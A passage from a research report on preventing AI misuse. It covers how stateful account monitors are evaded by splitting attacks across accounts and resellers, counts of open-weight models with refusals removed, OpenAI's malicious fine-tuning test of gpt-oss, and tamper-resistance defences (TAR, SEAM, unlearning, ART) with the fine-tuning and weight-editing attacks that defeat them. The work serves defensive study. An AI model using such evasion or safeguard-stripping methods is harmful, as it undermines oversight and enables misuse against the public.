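| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0 | 3.6 |

Detectors clearly catch more attacks when they look across sessions. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message detector, the other one with a memory, and that gap could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. The 20-message detector's catch rate then fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

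If one account in 1,000 is malicious, only about 2% of Magnet's flags would be correct. Some of the test's harmless cases were failed attacks, so the false positive rate for honest customers might be lower. But because Magnet's inventory is permanent, harmless accounts would collect more matches over time, which a short test can't reveal. A web developer may write a login form in March and email-sending code in October, and Magnet's list for phishing includes both. Suppose an attack has five components, each with a 20% chance of coming up in a year of ordinary work. About 6% of harmless accounts would collect at least three within a year, and about 48% would within three years. The provider could delete old entries, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire.

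Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and it has no record of what a customer obtains elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that weak models completed more malicious tasks with help from a frontier model than either kind of model did alone. The frontier model's provider sees only the requests sent to it, and the rest of the work happens on another company's servers or the attacker's own computer. Providers could compare records, but they would have to share far more about their customers than the technical indicators Anthropic describes.

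### False accounts and resellers

Every monitor that tracks accounts treats each one as a separate person. If an attacker spreads five components over five accounts, Magnet has only one component to examine in each. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as do Isak and Dressman, but neither group tested its monitor against an attacker using several accounts.

Attackers can also buy access from resellers. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. This makes stateful monitoring less reliable, because one attacker's requests may be scattered among many accounts, and a single account may combine many honest people's requests and appear to be collecting the parts of an attack.

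Some legitimate resellers remove the information a provider would use to trace a request. NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies they accuse used third-party aggregators that automatically obscure user details, as well as a grey market of proxies. A distiller may not need an account at all. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

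A provider can respond by monitoring groups of linked accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking them through payment cards, device fingerprints, login tokens or IP addresses, all of which are harder to replace than a username. Shared payment methods were among the signs that connected the DeepSeek accounts. But a university may share a few IP addresses and a company may pay for all its staff with one card, so a shared identifier can also connect innocent people to an attacker, which makes it a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

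Banning accounts can disrupt an operation even when replacements are available. Brown and colleagues point to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The operators had split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible on their own. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts, but it didn't say how the operators had spread their work across them, so the case doesn't show how well bans would work against someone who changes accounts often.

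### Customer verification and tiered access

Customer verification makes new accounts harder to obtain. A provider can require a working payment method, check a company's registration or ask for identity documents. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could rely on the identity checks that banks already carry out by law, rather than collecting the documents themselves.

Verification deters attackers more when they need more accounts. If it raised the price of a usable false account from $1 to $50, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million instead of $20,000, while someone dividing a single task among five accounts would pay $250 instead of $5. Verification should therefore hinder industrial distillation much more than a determined individual. It fails if the verified customer is a reseller, because the provider hasn't checked the people the reseller sells access to.

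Under tiered access, a provider asks for more evidence from customers, or monitors them more closely, as the capability on offer becomes more dangerous. Providers already do this to some extent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and AWS retains traffic to Anthropic's most capable models for longer than traffic to many other models. Stronger protection of the top tier can push attackers down to the next one. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found the defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This counts as a success only if Opus 4.6 is much less useful for the same purpose.

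Special programmes for trusted groups attract impostors. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks also burden honest applicants. A student or an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a delay of several weeks can matter more to them than to a large company. Security researchers also tend to ask questions that monitors flag, so they have the most to gain from a tier that recognises their work.

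Verification and monitoring together also give the provider a record of what named people asked. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism over users, and Anthropic's findings show how revealing the records can be. Free Press Journal reports that Moonshot passed on a request from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to belong to China's military, asking whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Requests through DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. These users did not know that their requests were reaching Anthropic.

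A provider can reduce the risk by storing less data. Magnet needs only a row of ones and zeros for each account, so the provider could delete the conversations after extracting that row. But a reviewer who has only the row can't tell a phishing kit from a web developer's ordinary work, and a customer who wants to appeal has no evidence to cite. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for a short period and let staff read it only after a flag, though a slow attack may outlast that period.

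Verified customers can reasonably expect fewer interruptions in return for what they disclose. If one in 10,000 verified accounts were malicious, rather than one in 1,000, only about 0.2% of Magnet's flags on verified accounts would be correct, so the provider would have good reason to set a higher threshold for flagging them. But a higher threshold also makes a verified account more valuable to steal or rent, so the provider would still need to watch for sudden changes in its use.

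## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

Monitoring, account bans and identity checks all need a provider between the customer and the model. An open-weight model has only the safeguards in its weights, and many people have removed refusals from such models. It is harder to establish how many altered models are in use and what harm they do.

### How many altered models there are

In May 2026, a Financial Times investigation, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reported more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads. Both figures are claims by the developer of the software used to alter them. The same month, NPR, in a piece republished by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 altered models, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR's count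 covers only one method of removing refusals, which edits the weights without further training.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 matching repositories, with 43.1 million downloads in total. These repositories made up about 0.4% of the site's two million models. For comparison, one unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

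Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used models' ancestry as well as their labels to find those likely to lack safeguards. They mapped which models and datasets came from which others, and identified 11,598 such models. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most useful census because it separates original altered models from copies. Of 12,360 repositories, only 3,471 were originals. Another 8,164 were copies compressed or repackaged, usually to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were harmful datasets or blends of several models.

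| Source | Items counted | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models inferred to lack safeguards | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching certain keywords | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original altered models | March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one tool | May 2026 | over 3,500 |
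| WXXI News | Models altered by one method | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Repositories advertising a lack of safeguards | Autumn 2026 | over 29,000 |

These numbers can't show a trend because each was counted differently. 10a Labs gives better evidence of growth because it used one method for the whole period from January 2024. It counted about 89 original altered models published per month before the automated tool in the Financial Times story appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. The tool accounted for roughly 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 46% comes to about 155 per month, so production by other methods seems to have grown too.

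The same data allow a rough check of the tool maker's figure of 3,500. They imply that people made about 180 originals a month with his software, or about 1,200 by May 2026. If each had the average 2.4 copies, originals and copies together would total about 4,000. His figure is believable if it includes copies, but probably too high if it doesn't, unless production rose sharply after March.

### What the counts miss

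Duplicates inflate every count of repositories. In 10a Labs' data, 28% of repositories were originals. If the same share applied to Tech Against Terrorism's 29,000 repositories, they would contain about 8,000 distinct altered models.

Some of the models were never altered to remove safeguards. Lin and colleagues include Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads and was released without built-in moderation. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which may describe a model's purpose rather than its lack of refusals. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check its decisions against human judgement, so the sorting's error rate is unknown.

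Download figures are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face counts a repository's downloads but doesn't publish how many people made them. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine has to download it again. An automated test that fetches a model 50 times a day would add over 18,000 downloads a year without adding a user. But one download can also serve thousands of people through an application. Sokhansanj also had no download data for about a tenth of the repositories.

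The counts also leave out private copies and most other hosting sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. This makes a model difficult to withdraw, because copies remain in other people's accounts even if its maker deletes the original.

A download also doesn't show what the user wanted. According to WXXI News, security researchers use models that don't refuse requests to study attacks, and police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other users simply dislike being refused. To get a better idea of what people use altered models for, 10a Labs examined 1,643 GitHub projects that use them. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each.

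10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This broad category includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover a good deal of lawful adult fiction. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The average project had about seven stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), so many probably have few users. The other 75% of projects could serve lawful or harmful purposes, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which.

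### Skill, time and hardware

Removing a model's refusals no longer requires knowledge of how language models work. The Financial Times used a tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the tool's developer said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once called for a senior data scientist and now takes a laptop costing about $400.

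A laptop at that price can't run the most capable open-weight models. Altered models are mostly small, and 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' census held models with three to eight billion parameters. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes considerable computing power and expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

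Hosted services weaken this protection, because one skilled operator can alter a large model and rent it to people who couldn't run it themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. By September 2026, SC Media was reporting on a company that offers altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The company presents the service as a tool for security testing but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. GLM-5.3 is one of the models that Tse and colleagues expect to be hard for ordinary attackers to use, and its developer, Z.AI, co-wrote their framework.

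A hosted service does restore a point of control, if its operator chooses to use it or a law requires it.

### How much capability survives

Altered models comply with most harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. Counting partial answers as compliance, the altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the replies and agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300. The two groups contained different models, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how alteration changed any one of them.

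Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. Compliance therefore has to be weighed together with accuracy.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, combines the two quantities. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* defines a model's effective dangerous capability as

effective capability = accuracy × compliance rate

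where accuracy comes from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the compliance rate from a separate set of harmful requests. The safety gap is the effective capability after someone removes the safeguards, minus the effective capability before. Suppose a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its effective capability is 6%. If alteration raises compliance to 95% and lowers accuracy to 57%, effective capability rises to about 54%, and the gap is 48 percentage points. Losing three points of accuracy hardly matters beside the change in compliance.

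The formula overstates the danger of weak models. The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. At 95% compliance, the formula would give that model an effective capability of about 24%. The formula also assumes a model is equally accurate on the requests it answers and those it refuses.

Altered models become more worrying as open-weight models improve, because once they comply with close to 100% of harmful requests, almost all of the remaining difference between them is in what they know and can do.

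Most altered models in circulation are compressed copies, and compression reduces accuracy somewhat. Sokhansanj concludes that these copies generally remain good enough for most practical purposes. OpenAI's gpt-oss is stronger evidence that altered models stay capable, because it kept its general performance after losing nearly all its refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers have often reported how reliably a new open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, but those results describe the model before anyone has changed it. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested gpt-oss after malicious training. They assumed an attacker who could afford extensive further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

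The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory protocols, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

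OpenAI tested whether the trained model would reach the level its safety policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It used its closed model o3 as a reference point because it had judged o3 to be below that level. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, so that refusals would not affect the comparison of the two models' capabilities. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

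| Test | Result for gpt-oss after training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio, against o3 | About equal on average |
| SecureBio's tests, against DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slight gain, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Simulated network attacks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

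SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the trained model performed as well as o3. This is less reassuring than OpenAI's own result, which was that the model performed worse than o3. But it doesn't contradict the overall finding, because o3 was itself below High.

Training helped much less in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Web browsing also helped little. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

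OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open-weight models, and OpenAI released it.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI had adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that it considered most urgent. METR noted that results exceeded the baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in protocols, so the judgement that gpt-oss fell short of High depended heavily on that test.

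### Objections to the test

Comparing a model with other open-weight models measures only relative risk, and those models keep improving. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some test and real danger begins at 70. If each new release scores 4 points higher than the one before, each adds only a little, but the fifth reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The comparison with High does this to some extent, but only as of the day of the test.

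Open-weight models may also not have stayed below High for long. In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that holds for biology, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. The estimates describe general capability, so they are a reason to test newer open-weight models rather than evidence that those models have reached High.

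A second difficulty is that some attackers, such as governments, could spend more than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also list ways their work may have fallen short: their training data were limited, they gave the model fairly simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. Because the weights remain available, an attacker can address any of these limits later, using methods that didn't exist in August 2025.

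The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. Needing that many tries would probably deter someone attacking a live system, where failed attempts can attract attention. It is much less of an obstacle to someone searching a copy of a program offline for weaknesses.

Most attackers, though, have a far smaller budget than OpenAI used. Few have its training software or its specialists, and some of the biology data required more expertise than a novice would have. The test therefore probably overstates what an ordinary criminal could achieve with gpt-oss in 2025, though it may understate what a state could achieve with it over several years. The comparison with rival open-weight models probably also overstates the added risk from gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious training, so they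 were probably more capable than their scores suggest.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for open-weight models than for closed ones, since a developer can't restrict access later if the estimate proves wrong.

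Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would use their method, but it isn't clear that any has done so for a model released in 2026. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the documentation for the open-weight model that Meta released in August, lists chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Assessing those risks in the released model differs from first training it to be as dangerous as possible. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous safety evaluations, and a person close to Meta said the company withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither said whether the testing includes malicious fine-tuning.

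### Evidence of actual harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Producing these images is itself abuse, so the harm occurs as soon as the model generates them. Image models also tend to be much smaller than language models, which makes them easier to alter and run at home.

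For text models, there is good evidence that people build and sell harmful services, but less evidence about what happens to the victims. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications listed in online directories and found 52 that used uncensored models. These offered erotic role-play, some of it involving children, as well as hacking help and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

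NPR's examples are individual reports. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was advised to use a tool that removes refusals. Both reports show intent, but not that an altered model helped anyone complete an attack or a fraud. People have also used chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan violence, so even a confirmed case would not establish how much the alteration had contributed.

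For biological weapons, the evidence consists of test results such as OpenAI's. These results don't show that anyone has used an altered model to make a weapon, and the tests can't reproduce the laboratory work needed to make one.

The lack of a known attack is only weak reassurance, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it. If investigators discovered an altered model's role in only 5% of the serious crimes it contributed to, there would be a 60% chance that they had traced none of the first ten to an altered model. A large biological attack would be far harder to miss than a fraud, so the absence of any known case is stronger evidence that no attack on that scale has happened. But it is little evidence about what the next generation of open-weight models will make possible, since they would be more useful to an attacker once their refusals were removed.

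## Training open models to resist tampering

Because fine-tuning so easily undoes refusal training, researchers have looked for ways to train an open-weight model that is harder to alter.

### Rehearsing attacks during training

One approach is to attack the model repeatedly during its training and correct it each time. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats this cycle:

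1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful material for several steps (a step is one update of the weights).
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Work out which small change to the copy's weights would make it less harmful, and apply that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, adjust the original model to preserve its ordinary abilities.

The third step is an approximation because the exact calculation, which would trace how each original weight affected the whole simulated attack, may not be feasible.

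In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR measures the harm left after the attack, using D_TR, a dataset of hazardous material. L_retain measures the loss of ordinary ability, using D_retain, a dataset of harmless text. λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each term counts. The L_retain term is essential because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it highly tamper-resistant but useless.

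The second part is itself a sum of two terms:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

E is now the average over harmless texts x, and L_LM is the model's usual error in predicting the next token. h_θ(x) is the model's internal activity as it reads x, and h₀(x) is its activity on the same text before the simulated attacks began. The squared distance between them penalises the model for changing how it processes harmless text.

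The results depend heavily on the choice of L_TR. Earlier work simply maximised the attacker's own loss, which is the error in predicting hazardous text. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss became very high for the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

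p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability evenly across the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, it is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Training for high entropy eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout its run. When the aim is to preserve refusals instead of suppressing knowledge, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful reply.

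### Why a flat region protects only nearby

An attacker fine-tunes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces a loss function. If the developer can make that function nearly flat around the released weights, each step will change the weights very little.

Suppose a model has a single weight w. The developer releases it at w = 0, and it becomes harmful at w = 1. At each step the attacker makes the update

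w ← w − η · L′(w)

where L′(w) is the slope of the attacker's loss and η is the step size, here 0.1. In an unprotected model with a slope of −1 everywhere, each step moves w by 0.1, and the attack takes 10 steps.

Now suppose the developer flattens the slope to −0.01 between w = 0 and w = 0.2. Each step in that region moves w by only 0.001, so crossing it takes 200 steps. The remaining distance takes eight, so the whole attack takes 208 steps, about 21 times as many as before. But an attacker who can move w past 0.2 in a single change needs only eight more steps.

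The developer can widen the flat region by simulating longer attacks, but this requires more compute during training. A real model also has billions of weights, so an attacker may leave the flat region in a direction that none of the simulated attacks took.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, a method from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), does not try to stop the attacker from training the model. It arranges the weights so that harmful training also damages the model's general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its objective in a form equivalent to

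L_SEAM(θ) = −log CE(θ; y⁻) + cos( g_harm, g_benign ) + λ · CE(θ; y⁺)

CE(θ; y) is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model with weights θ assigns the reply y a low probability. The reply y⁻ is harmful and y⁺ is a refusal. The gradients g_harm and g_benign contain the slope of the loss for every weight, on harmful and ordinary replies respectively. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The number λ sets the importance of the last term.

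The middle term sets the trap. A harmful training step changes the weights by −η · g_harm, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by approximately

−η · ( g_harm · g_benign )

In a two-weight model, the loss gradient might be g_harm = (1, 0) on harmful data and g_benign = (−0.8, 0.6) on ordinary tasks, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −0.8, so one training step on harmful data raises the loss on ordinary tasks by about 0.08. If the gradients were identical, the same step would lower that loss by about 0.1.

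A short attack might finish before it does much damage. The first term addresses this by making harmful replies less likely at the start, so the attacker needs more steps. The last term keeps the model stable by training it on refusals.

SEAM's protection is local as well, because the calculation above holds for a small step from the released weights, and each step changes both gradients. The protection also works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient, so it does nothing against someone who removes refusals without training.

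### Trying to erase knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model that has already learned it. The developer chooses a forget set, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set of material the model should still know. Some methods raise the model's prediction error on the forget set. Others scramble its internal activity, as Tamirisa and colleagues did before applying TAR to hazardous knowledge. In simplified form, that method minimises

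−E[ cos( h_θ(x), r ) ] + λ · L_retain

where x is a text from the forget set, h_θ(x) is the model's internal activity as it reads the text, and r is a random vector. The first term pushes the activity towards the random vector, so that later layers have little to work with. The second again preserves ordinary ability.

Researchers often test unlearning on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to hazardous information, without asking for that information directly. Random guessing scores 25%, so successful unlearning should bring a model's score close to 25% while leaving its scores on other benchmarks unchanged.

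But a model that scores 25% may still have the knowledge and be unable to reach it, and the evidence points to this explanation. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model expert biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

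Some researchers have proposed teaching the model false information about hazardous procedures. Casper and colleagues consider this a possible complement to refusals and unlearning, but note that the false beliefs don't reliably carry over to new situations and that changing one belief can disturb others.

### How small changes overturned claims of durability

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including some they added because those attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. They reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then re-examined TAR and a related method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They describe stronger claims for TAR, of resistance to 28 attacks for up to 5,000 steps.

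RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the developers' model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the most harmful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. They reproduced the published result when they restored the original fixed order, so the original figures were accurate but depended on a single ordering.

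TAR also failed under some random seeds when Qi and colleagues reran attacks from the original paper. Running the same attack with different training software, slightly changing its settings, or rewording the template that presents the test questions could also alter the results drastically.

Randomness in an attack's results matters because an attacker with the weights can retry without limit, and no provider is counting the failed attempts. An attack that works in 20% of runs will probably fail if a developer tests it once, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

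Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns users who might remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns anyone determined to remove it. A method can improve average-case safety without achieving worst-case security. They compare a good security claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim about a model should likewise specify the kind of tampering, the attacker's budget and the number of attempts.

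Independent researchers have confirmed much less resistance to tampering than developers claim. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or steps, but the best independently confirmed resistance lasts only several hundred steps.

### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly to stop each research group from choosing its own test. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 configurations of each attack to find the most harmful result. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR.

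They defined lost usefulness as

loss = (M_before − M_after) / M_before

where M is the MMLU-Pro score, and applied their limit of one-tenth to this figure, so a model that began at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. One test of knowledge and reasoning can't represent every use of a model, but it was a reasonable proxy. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

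All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table ranks six of them from most to least resistant.

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL, another defence | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no added defence | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 |
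| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |

TAR did best of these six, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. By the benchmark's formula, the defence lowered the score for honest users by 60%, six times the loss that Hossain and colleagues allowed an attacker to cause. About 8 points of the drop came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

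The differences among the other models are too small to guide which one to release. Extra training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models somewhat more resistant but slightly increased the harmfulness attackers could obtain from Llama 3 models, apparently because those models gave better answers once they complied. The few larger models tested were not more resistant than smaller ones. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

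Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two more defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

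Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data were harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 under every setting of the two defences in this experiment. This is as expected from the one-weight example, since a short, weak attack may never leave the flat region.

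### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues found that attacks needing no fine-tuning raised the success rate against TAR and SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR's starting rate was higher on one benchmark, where the model complied with 29% of requests before any attack. The paper reports both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same attack on TAR with that benchmark, so the exact size of TAR's advantage over SEAM is uncertain.

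The finding still exposes a gap in the reasoning behind both defences, which were designed as if an attacker had to train the model to behave harmfully. A model that refuses harmful requests usually still has the hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it more easily in other ways.

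Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. Abliteration is the name for editing a model's weights to suppress the internal activity behind its refusals. ART follows the same plan as TAR but simulates this edit instead of a fine-tuning attack. At each training step, it tries the edit at every layer of the model and keeps the most damaging version. It then changes the original weights to minimise

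−γ_ar · log( CE(θ̃; y⁻) + ε ) + γ_ret · CE(θ; y⁺)

Here θ̃ is the set of weights after the simulated edit, y⁻ is a harmful reply, and y⁺ is an acceptable one. The first term makes harmful replies unlikely even in the edited model, and the second keeps acceptable replies likely in the original. The numbers γ_ar and γ_ret balance the two terms, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

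According to the paper's summary, ART reduces attack success rates by 10% to 20%. The detailed results show that these figures are percentage points and that the reduction varies more widely than the summary suggests. The table gives the weight-editing attack's success rates in per cent.

| Model and existing defence | Without ART | With ART | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
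| Gemma 3 1B, none | 93 | 49 | 44 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B, SEAM | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B, TAR | 76 | 55 | 21 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 99 | 65 | 34 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SEAM | 98 | 78 | 20 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAR | 83 | 67 | 16 | 19% |

ART worked best against this attack when used alone, but it gave no protection against fine-tuning. On Llama, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time without any defence and 76.8% with ART. Combining ART with TAR reduced the rate to 43.0%, while combining it with SEAM left it at 73.6%. Even the best combination failed against about two-fifths of harmful requests after fine-tuning and two-thirds after the edit.

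These defences also make models less useful. Gemma refused 11% of harmless requests with ART and none without it. TAR lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, which supports Hossain and colleagues' finding that TAR seriously damages general ability. SEAM lowered the score less, to 63.0%.

### Is a higher cost worth having?

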